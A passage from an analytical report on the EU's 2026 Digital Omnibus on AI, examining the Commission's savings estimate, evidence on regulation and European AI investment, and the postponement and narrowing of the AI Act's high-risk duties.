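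Anjinho closed the three cases on 23 June 2026. She welcomed the Commission's promise to record and explain future exceptions but found many of its commitments too vague. The list of factors that could make a law urgent included "political context", which might cover almost anything. The Commission had also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which make a law work better without significantly altering its objectives and may face different requirements from major bills. The Commission had described its AI amendments in much the same terms. Anjinho could not yet judge the new category because its details were unclear, and said her office would watch how the Commission applied its revised rules in future cases.

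## The savings estimate and the evidence that AI rules hold Europe back

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the bill that became the Digital Omnibus on AI, came with an estimate that the changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Commission staff added five items to reach this total and listed all of them as savings that recur every year. Even the higher figure is a little over 1% of the €37.5 billion a year that the Commission wants to cut from the administrative costs of EU law.

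| Measure | Calculation | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start for the high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
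| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The first two items make up about 98% of the total at either end of the range.

One of the smaller items seems to contain an error. The EU has about 38,000 small mid-caps. Staff assumed that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect a tenth of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the staff wrote 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41% is left out. Correcting this would take only about €1.5 million off the total, but a full impact assessment goes to a review board, which might have caught the error.

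### The AI literacy duty

The plan to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI accounts for half of the higher total and three-quarters of the lower one.

The number of companies comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Of 1.65 million enterprises with at least ten employees, 13.5%, or 222,750, used AI in 2024. The cost per company is much less certain. In the Commission's survey of AI Pact members, 36% of respondents put their extra cost at no more than €10,000 a year, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 11% at more than that. Large companies were overrepresented, and many companies would train their staff without a legal duty, so Commission staff settled on an average of "up to" €1,000. They were right to go lower, but that particular figure can't be derived from the survey. The saving would be €67 million at €300 per company and €668 million at €3,000.

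Staff then used this maximum in both the low and high totals, so the true lower limit of the estimate must be below €297.2 million.

The count of companies soon went out of date. Eurostat found that 19.95% of enterprises used AI in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). By the Commission's method, that raises the saving to about €329 million. Staff similarly projected a saving of €1.24 billion if the EU meets its target of 75% by 2030. The estimated saving grows as more companies use AI, but all of it would be a net gain for Europe only if the training were worthless. Staff argued that the duty was failing to achieve its purpose, but they did not try to value the training that companies had given because of it.

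Calling training an administrative cost is also odd, because teaching recruiters to question a CV-screening tool changes how they work. By classifying it as administrative, the Commission could count the removal of a substantive training duty towards its target for cutting paperwork.

### Registration of exempt systems

Providers would no longer have to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk class. Staff worked out the saving as follows:

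222,750 companies × 1/3 that develop AI × 10% with high-risk uses × 20% exempt × €100 = €148,500

The €100 is the cost of two and a half hours of work at €40 an hour. Most of these inputs are guesses, but the estimate would still be small if they were wrong by a factor of ten. The saving also probably doesn't recur every year, since a company registers itself once and each new system once.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) uses this item as an example of costs the Commission left out. Authorities could use the register to find companies that had wrongly declared themselves exempt, and without it they may have to spend more on enforcement. The Commission put the cost of an official at €60,000 a year, so the entire saving would pay for about two and a half officials. If the authorities of 27 countries together need more additional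 staff than that, the extra public spending would exceed the companies' saving.

### The later start for high-risk duties

The Commission argued that this saving was possible because compliance costs more without harmonised standards. To measure the difference, it asked AI Pact members how much more they would expect to pay without them. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% could not give a figure.

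Staff reported an average of 34% without showing how they got it. One can reproduce it by using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no figure:

0.20 × 80% + 0.1333 × 65% + 0.2667 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% ≈ 34%

But it was a mistake to count companies that didn't know their extra cost as having none. Without them, the average rises to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

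The small sample is a bigger problem. The survey had 44 responses, and the percentages for this question fit either 15 or 30 answers. If there were 15, three companies account for nearly half of the 34%. They were also predicting the cost of a situation that none had yet faced.

Staff then entered the result as a yearly saving, which makes little sense for a delay. The Commission said its whole digital package would save businesses about €5 billion by 2029. That figure equals the one-off savings plus exactly three years of the recurring ones, including €204 million a year for the delay. But under the proposal the last high-risk duties would start by August 2028, so the delay could save nothing in 2029. However, staff did not count the ordinary compliance costs that companies would put off during the delay. Companies would still pay most of these costs later, but a company that withdraws a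 tool before the new date avoids them.

### The 2021 figures behind the estimate

The €200 million to €600 million in this calculation goes back to the impact assessment for the original AI Act. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the five groups of requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, if the provider wasn't already doing anything they required. The Commission subtracted €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because companies would have to make sure their product works even without the law, and €7,764 for human oversight, which the user of the system pays for. That left €10,780, which it reduced by about a third for other things companies already do.

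The result was the estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission treated this as 4% to 5% of development costs and applied that share to a forecast of €65 billion in European AI investment in 2025, which gave about €3 billion. It then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk and published a maximum cost of €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for outside assessments.

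The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, put the cost far higher in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), at more than €30 billion by 2025. It also predicted that European investment in AI would fall by 20%, Tech Monitor reported. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had helped produce the Commission's cost study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused the study. The Center had apparently applied the 17% figure to all spending on AI, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems and most companies already met some of them. CEPS was right about both errors, which are large enough to make the €30 billion estimate useless.

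But the Center had a better point about quality management systems, the written procedures a provider must have for design, testing and record-keeping. CEPS estimated that setting up a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left this cost out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer, but a start-up that sells a CV-screening tool may well have none, and could then pay more for quality management than the €170,000 the Commission allowed for developing the tool.

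The estimate that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk was another weak point. Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, asked for a substitute assessment because he thought the law's definition was too broad for the share to be that low. His doubts have some support. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 AI systems and found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear.

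The burden on a small vendor could therefore be many times the official average, even though the total for Europe is far below what the critics claimed. The omnibus addressed this by extending simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized firms, which Commission staff expected to help about 7,000 companies. They gave no figure for the saving, so the savings estimate leaves out what may be the most valuable change for small firms.

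### Costs and benefits without a price

The Jacques Delors Centre's main criticism is that the Commission described its work as a cost-benefit analysis but counted only savings. Under the Commission's own guidelines, an estimate of savings should come with an assessment of indirect costs and lost benefits. For example, governments that take over promoting AI training will have to spend money on it, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 may have to adapt again. The Centre doesn't estimate these costs either, so its criticism shows that the net saving is unknown, not that it is negative.

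The savings estimate's most important omission is the value of the protection the rules provide. Commission staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, although the bill's explanatory memorandum said no change was expected. They called the delay proportionate because rules that companies could not follow in practice would restrict the freedom to run a business. They did not estimate how many people would go without protection or how much harm they might suffer.

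Spread over the EU's roughly 450 million residents, a saving of €204 million comes to about 45 cents each. An extra year of checks on the systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and migrants could be worth more or less than that, depending on how often the systems fail and how many failures the checks would catch. The Commission had no data on either.

In 2021 the Commission had been more direct about the conflict. Its impact assessment gave the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if the provider were allowed to let it discriminate against women. The Commission wrote that in such a case the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business.

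Estimates of the benefits of AI rules can be just as fragile as estimates of the costs. In 2020 the European Parliament's research service predicted that a common EU framework for AI ethics would add €294.9 billion to economic output by 2030, compared with separate national rules. That is several hundred times the yearly saving from the omnibus, but comparing the two figures does not settle whether the benefits of AI rules outweigh their costs.

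### When the gap opened

Savings of a few hundred million euros a year cannot close Europe's gap in AI. The economic case for lighter rules therefore depends on the larger claim that regulation discourages investments and products, a loss that compliance budgets don't measure. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on the figures in the Commission's table.

It is hard to blame the AI Act for Europe's gap in AI investment, because the gap is older than the Act. In 2016, more than four years before the Commission proposed the law, Europe had only about a quarter as much AI investment as North America, according to figures in the 2020 White Paper. By 2023, AI companies in the EU were getting about an eighth as much venture capital as American ones, according to Draghi's report. The two comparisons measure different things, but they suggest that the gap grew while the Act was being negotiated.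 They don't show that the Act was the reason, because American investment was also soaring after the release of ChatGPT.

The high-risk duties have never applied, so they can have held companies back only through anticipation. In 2022 appliedAI and several partner organisations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. Half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. But the start-ups were reacting to a draft they had an interest in changing, and those considering a move would not necessarily make one.

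Economists could test for anticipation more directly by comparing investment in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, with investment in other kinds of AI. They would need figures for both Europe and the United States from before and after April 2021. If the Act was deterring investors, Europe should have fallen further behind the United States in high-risk uses than in other kinds of AI. Neither Draghi's report nor the Commission's staff document contains such a comparison.

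### What research on the GDPR found

The best evidence that European rules hold back technology companies concerns the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. In a working paper that year, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. They estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend. They noted that this was a short-run effect and may partly reflect investors waiting to see how authorities would apply the law.

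In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared probably collected data they shouldn't have, so the fall in new apps is more worrying. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would have been good.

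These studies make it hard to argue that digital regulation costs nothing, but they are harder to apply to the AI Act. The GDPR covers far more companies than the Act's high-risk duties do, and it restricts the use of data, which nearly all digital businesses need, whereas the AI Act mostly requires companies to test and document what they make.

The research also offers little evidence that such laws hurt European companies in particular. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that companies around the world with more exposure to the GDPR through their European customers lost about 8% of their profits on average. Small technology firms suffered most, while the largest showed no clear loss. Europe has few technology giants, so an equally strict rule for everyone may still favour American companies. This is a good argument for helping small firms comply, but a weaker one for relief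 that large foreign companies would also get.

### Withheld products and company surveys

Delayed product launches are the most visible evidence that rules affect AI in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States, because the Irish data protection authority had questions about it. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its AI features in the EU, and iPhone users there got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU.

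None of these companies gave the high-risk rules as its reason. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and the other two cases concerned data protection. Such delays hurt European users and businesses that want the latest tools. They explain less about why Europe builds few leading models, because a European developer gains a little time whenever an American rival delays a launch there.

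Surveys of companies measure the use of AI more than its development, and legal worries are prominent in them.

| Obstacle | Eurostat, 2025: companies that had considered AI | Eurobarometer, October 2026: small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 48% |
| Legal uncertainty | 54% | 49% |
| Data protection concerns | 53% | Not reported |
| High costs | Not reported | 50% |

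The Eurostat figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by BCCI, a Bulgarian business chamber, and the others from The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The percentages are much smaller as shares of all companies. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that only 10.5% of companies with 50 to 249 employees named a lack of expertise and 7.5% named unclear legal consequences. Lack of expertise ranks first in both counts, and legal questions have considerable weight in both.

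A company that complains of legal uncertainty may want a clearer law, not necessarily a lighter one, and its uncertainty may concern copyright, data protection or liability as much as the AI Act. The omnibus also added to the uncertainty for a while, because from November 2025 until the following summer nobody could be sure which date would apply. The largest saving in the Commission's estimate comes from dropping a training duty, which is awkward because companies in the Eurostat survey named a lack of expertise as an obstacle more often than anything else. The duty required a basic understanding of AI and would not have produced engineers, but the companies do seem to need more training of some kind.

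The most careful study of these surveys is by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They used data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025 and related AI adoption to companies' reported obstacles, their skills and national policies. A lack of data or expertise and poor fit with existing systems were associated with lower adoption, and this link grew stronger over the period. The link with legal, ethical and privacy concerns grew weaker. One would expect it to have grown stronger if the approaching AI Act had increasingly held back adoption.

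But Cette and colleagues also have results that favour deregulation. Adoption was lower where countries regulated digital markets heavily, and where strict job protection made it hard to reorganise staff in industries with high turnover. Rules that limit competition among suppliers, for instance in energy and communications, were also associated with lower adoption. These are correlations, and the policy measures date from before 2021, so none covers the AI Act. The results suggest that regulation matters, but mostly rules that the omnibus didn't change.

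Adoption also varies widely under the same EU law. In 2025 about 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with 9% in Cyprus. Germany reached 37% in 2026, and 73% among its large companies, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. A common regulation cannot explain these differences, though it could still lower adoption everywhere. The European average rose by 6.5 percentage points in 2025, the year the first parts of the Act took effect.

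### Other explanations for the gap

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that Europe's weakness in technology has causes other than regulation: a market still divided by national rules and languages, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and a poor record of attracting foreign talent. She also notes that Europe had failed to produce companies like Google and Amazon long before the GDPR.

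The capital gap is clear in AI. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, an exceptional sum for a European start-up, and Anthropic raised $13 billion. Investors may avoid Europe partly because of its rules, as the study of venture deals after the GDPR suggests, but a 17.6% fall in the number of deals is much smaller than a gap of eight to one.

Computing power is just as unevenly distributed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Energy prices contribute to Europe's small share, since European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi's report. Energy prices matter less for where AI companies are founded, because a start-up in Paris with enough money can rent computers in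 Virginia.

The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries have the same effect as a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Economists infer such figures from how little countries trade with each other, so the figures also include the effects of differences in language and taste that no law can remove. Still, fragmentation is a problem, and common EU rules such as the AI Act can reduce it.

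Business groups also look beyond regulation when they discuss what companies need. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) is a study for Eurochambres, the association of chambers of commerce. In the foreword, the Eurochambres president calls skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organisational change essential to turning AI into measurable gains. He also asks for a supportive policy environment, as a complement to these.

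Bradford's argument is open to good objections. Europe had data protection law from 1995, so its lag before the GDPR does not rule out regulation in general as a cause. Two of the causes she names, bankruptcy law and the divided market, are partly regulatory. And if Europe lacks capital and talent, it has more reason to avoid imposing costs on the companies it does have. Her argument works well against the claim that digital rules are the main cause of the gap, but less well against the claim that they make it somewhat worse.

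The second claim is probably true of the GDPR, at least for small companies. That is a reason to look at data protection, insolvency and job protection law, each on its own merits. There is much less reason to expect that postponing tests of hiring software will help Europe build leading AI models, because training a model never required those tests.

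## The postponement of the high-risk rules, November 2025 to December 2026

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in most products under Annex I. The Commission had proposed these as the latest dates, with an earlier start if companies had the tools they needed to comply. Parliament and the Council kept the dates but removed the possibility of an earlier start.

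| | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission declares support tools ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that declaration, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Same as other Annex I products | Comparable requirements in machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
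| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

### How the trigger would have worked

The Commission wanted to link the start of the rules to harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. Once it adopted a decision confirming that these gave companies adequate support, the rules would apply six or twelve months later, depending on the type of system. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have obliged the vendor of a CV-screening tool to comply from 1 September 2027 and the maker of an AI-based medical device from 1 March 2028.

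If the Commission adopted no decision, the rules would still start on the latest dates. For Annex III systems, a decision after 2 June 2027 would not change the start date, because the six-month countdown would end after the latest date.

The Commission defended the idea in answers to national officials on 15 December 2025, filed as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It said the original timetable had not allowed enough time for preparation, and that a flexible start would avoid the same mistake. Asked what would happen if the standards were still missing in December 2027, it said that it was preparing guidelines to bridge the gap, and that standards are voluntary and companies can comply without them. Companies could also have complied without standards under the original August 2026 date, so the case for a delay was that compliance would be harder and more expensive without them,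 not impossible.

The proposal did not define "adequate" support. It was unclear whether seven finished standards out of ten would be enough, or whether guidelines alone would be. A vendor could therefore have followed the work on standards closely and still not known when its duties would start.

### Why Parliament and the Council wanted fixed dates

On 23 January, Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, proposed fixed dates. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), gives legal certainty and predictability for the market as the reasons.

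Twenty-one governments then commented on a revised draft, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their responses. Germany thought the trigger risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If it stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria and a bigger say for member states, whose authorities would supervise most of the systems. Estonia, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden also supported fixed dates.

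Germany wanted a shorter delay than the EU adopted. It asked for 12 months for both groups, which would have started the Annex III duties in August 2027. Austria preferred to start the rules on time and postpone only the penalties, so that authorities could give guidance or ask for corrections in the meantime. Austria's proposal resembled the grace period some businesses had requested in 2025.

Parliament chose the same dates as the Council. Its lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Their explanatory statement, quoted in PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, called a postponement necessary because standards, guidelines and national authorities were late. Parliament's March press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixing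 the dates.

Business groups disagreed about how to set the start dates for the high-risk rules. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, wanted the same fixed dates as Parliament and the Council. SMEunited, the small-business association, preferred dates tied to the standards, as did the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups.

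A fixed date makes budgeting easier. It also removes an incentive to delay standards, since many of the experts who write them come from industry, and under the trigger a slow standard could have meant a later start for their employers. But small firms lost some protection against late standards, because they must now comply in December 2027 even if the standards appear only a month before. The public also lost the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 January 2027, the Annex III duties would have begun that July, five months before the date in the law.

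Denmark noticed that the Council's draft, by postponing the whole chapter on high-risk systems, also postponed the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had already missed the original deadline of 2 February 2026. The final law exempts this duty from the postponement, but it doesn't include Denmark's request that the guidelines be available at least six months before the rules start.

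### From proposal to law

| Date | Step | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the law | |
| 20 January 2026 | EU data protection authorities give their opinion | |
| 13 March | Council agrees its position | |
| 18 March | Parliament's committees agree theirs | 101, 9, 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament adopts its position | 569, 45, 23 |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | |
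| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors approve the deal | |
| 2 June | Parliament's committees approve it | 93, 4, 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament approves it | 423, 57, 174 |
| 29 June | Council adopts the law | |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal | |
| 27 July | Entry into force | |

The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports the March committee vote, and Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports the June one.

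The data protection authorities were the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion, they supported the general aim of dealing with the Act's practical problems. According to Niestadt, they opposed ending either the registration of exempt systems or the duty to train staff, and wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to detect bias. Three days later, Cyprus proposed restoring a simpler form of registration and the stricter test for sensitive data. The Council of the EU described the change on sensitive data as aligned with the opinion.

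By late March, Parliament and the Council had agreed on the dates, but the delay might still not pass in time because it was part of a larger bill. Both institutions also wanted to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Finland had warned in February that new bans could push adoption closer to August, and Belgium supported a ban but did not want it to hold up the bill.

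To avoid this problem, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, had asked legislators in *AI omnibus* (February 2026) to pass the postponement separately and quickly, and to take more time over the other amendments. The EU had done this with its sustainability rules in 2025. Splitting the bill would have given companies certainty months earlier. It would also have let legislators debate the other amendments without a deadline, which might have suited critics of those amendments as well as industry.

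Parliament and the Council did not split the bill. On 17 April the Council's secretariat sent national ambassadors a new negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The negotiators still failed to agree that month (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They could not settle how to treat products under Annex I, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on 7 May, less than three months before the Annex III duties were originally due to apply.

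National ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). The same day, the Council promised in writing to accept Parliament's text, so Parliament's vote in June was the last real decision (European Parliament resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

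Support in Parliament fell from 89% of the votes in March to 65% in June. Most of the change came from abstentions, since only 12 more members voted against. The totals do not show whether the members who abstained thought the deal went too far or not far enough.

The two lead negotiators described the law differently in Parliament's announcement of the June vote. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and said that building technology companies in Europe and keeping them there had to become simpler. McNamara said the law was about legal certainty and preserved the Act's structure. Members could vote for the same dates either to help Europe compete or to fix a timetable that had failed.

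The law itself mainly gives the second reason for the dates. Recital 40 lists late standards, guidance and national authorities, and the risk of a significant rise in costs, but does not mention competitiveness. The aim "to enhance competitiveness and innovation" appears in recital 21, which covers companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product-safety law.

### The dispute over AI in industrial products

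Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, which include toys, lifts, medical devices and, until the amendment, machinery. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU is supposed to add corresponding AI requirements to the laws for those products over time.

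Manufacturers of Section A products therefore have two sets of rules to follow. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council that these could overlap or conflict. They wanted all AI requirements for products already covered by safety laws to be placed in those laws. Parliament went some way towards this in its March position, which would allow the AI Act's duties to be less strict for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The Council had asked only for guidance to help manufacturers comply with both sets of rules.

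Some product-safety laws were written without systems that learn from data in mind. An engineer can test whether a guard on a saw blade holds, but a vision system that recognises hands may fail only with gloves of an unusual colour. The AI Act's requirements on data, robustness and record-keeping are meant to catch such failures. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, which represents national medical associations, also warned that changes to laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation might mean the Act's safeguards no longer applied to medical devices.

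The Act already gave manufacturers some relief by letting them build the AI checks into the risk and quality management they carry out under product law. According to recital 37 of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". Yet recital 42 justifies the change for machinery on the grounds that the Act and machinery law might overlap. Both can be correct if the requirements differ but the paperwork and assessments partly coincide. In that case, however, guidance and joint standards would have dealt with much of the problem.

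The deal moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left the other eleven product laws in Section A. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

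If the Commission does this properly, a worker next to an AI-controlled robot should be about as safe as under the original plan. But the new arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the duties for a medical device start on a date set in law, while those for a robot also depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time, and it has missed AI Act deadlines before. Second, the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. A factory that buys the robot will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, although workplace safety law still applies.

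Makers of the other Section A products got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where their AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection. The amount of relief will depend on how strictly the Commission compares the two sets of rules, so manufacturers and patient groups will probably continue their dispute during the drafting.

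### What counts as a safety component

The amendment also clarified which AI in a product is high-risk. AI in a product that already needs an outside assessment is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The old definition covered a component with a safety function, or one whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Recital 7, in the Official Journal of the European Union, describes that definition as too unclear for companies to apply and says harmless systems could have been classified as high-risk.

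A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, better performance, automation or quality control is not a safety component if it has nothing to do with safety. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

Suppose a warehouse uses forklifts with three AI systems. The first detects people and applies the brakes, so it has a safety function. The second predicts when a tyre will wear out, to save money on maintenance. It is probably not a safety component, unless the operator relies on it to prevent accidents. The third chooses faster routes, which sounds like performance optimisation, but if a mistake could send the forklift into a pedestrian area, it is a safety component too. (Forklifts are machinery, so these systems now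 come under the Machinery Regulation, which will use the same classification.)

Because the provider decides a system's intended purpose, it could try to escape the rules by describing a safety system as a convenience. The test of what happens when the system fails makes this difficult, so the change looks more like a clarification than a weakening, at least for physical harm.

Under another clarification, AI in a product no longer becomes high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

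### What is missing until December 2027

The postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, the first of which defines them. The Commission told national officials, in slides published by the Council of the EU, that no AI system counts as high-risk until that definition applies. Other parts of the Act that refer to high-risk systems have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they have no practical effect while the definition is postponed.

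If a CV-screening tool ranks a job applicant too low for the recruiter to see in February 2027, the postponed high-risk duties will not yet apply to the tool's vendor or the employer. Under the original timetable, the vendor would have had to examine its training data for bias, test the tool, and keep a technical file. The employer would have had to put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell the applicant that it was using the tool.

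She also has no right to an explanation under Article 86. This article entitles people to a clear account of the role an Annex III system played in a decision with serious consequences for them, and of the main elements of the decision. It is in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk.

The same is true of registration in the EU database, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the vendor discovers in 2027 that its tool has been rejecting qualified women for a year, the AI Act doesn't require it to tell a regulator. An equality body can ask the authorities for documents that companies keep under the Act, but a vendor with no duty to write a technical file may not have one.

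Applicants lose less from the delay than comparing the two timetables suggests, because careful vendors may meet the requirements anyway and others would have complied badly without standards. The size of the loss is unknown, partly because the EU also postponed the incident reports and technical files that could have helped measure it.

### The laws that still protect people

When the Commission presented its proposal, a critic quoted by Euronews warned that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan "without their knowledge or consent". The applicant would still have some rights under EU data protection law, which the amended Act leaves in force.

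The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to review the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data in such a decision.

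The rejected job applicant might use the same argument if the recruiter looked only at the top five names. If the recruiter opened every file and treated the score as one factor among several, the decision was probably not solely automated, and these GDPR rights may not help her. Article 86 isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it would have covered both situations. The GDPR can also require the employer to assess the risks to applicants before using the tool, but it doesn't require the vendor to meet the AI Act's testing standards.

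EU equality law also applies, although rejected applicants still struggle to find the facts that would shift the burden of proof to the employer. Patients and workers who are physically injured can rely on existing product-safety law and, for products sold after 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive.

Parts of the AI Act also apply, such as the ban on inferring employees' emotions and the disclosure rule for chatbots. But most of the older laws help people only after something has gone wrong, and only if they find out, whereas the high-risk rules were meant to make companies look for problems beforehand.

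### Systems already on the market

For some systems the delay may be permanent. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before their start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026. The amendment moved it to the new start dates, which for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027.

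Under the original Act, a CV tool first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from its first day on sale. Now neither its vendor nor the employers who use it will ever have high-risk duties for it, as long as its design stays essentially the same. The same exemption covers every new Annex III system that reaches the market in the 16 months between the original and postponed start dates.

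According to Recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off date may keep selling other units of the same type and model without additional obligations or certification. A vendor could sell its tool to one customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2030, and every copy would count as an older system.

The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements. A company that finds a bias in its tool may hesitate to redesign it if that would trigger the full set of duties. But few AI products stay the same for long, and replacing the model inside a tool is probably a significant change, although the law sets no precise test. Customers may also prefer a tool that complies. The exemption will probably matter most for systems that buyers seldom replace, and less for tools that vendors update several times a year.

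Spain objected to the exemption during the negotiations, in comments published by the Council of the EU. It argued that the exemption leaves older systems without effective oversight and proposed requiring all of them to comply by 2 August 2030. Spain called this deadline highly desirable but not a red line, and the other governments did not write it into the law.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. The original Act set this date, and the omnibus reprints it unchanged. But because the rules for Annex III systems now start later, the time between their start and this deadline has fallen from four years to two years and eight months. More systems will need that time, since those sold to authorities between August 2026 and December 2027 now count as older systems.

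By August 2030, the high-risk rules should protect anyone who applies for a job at a city council, however old the council's hiring software is, but they may never protect applicants to a private company that uses equally old software.

### Standards and calls for a longer delay

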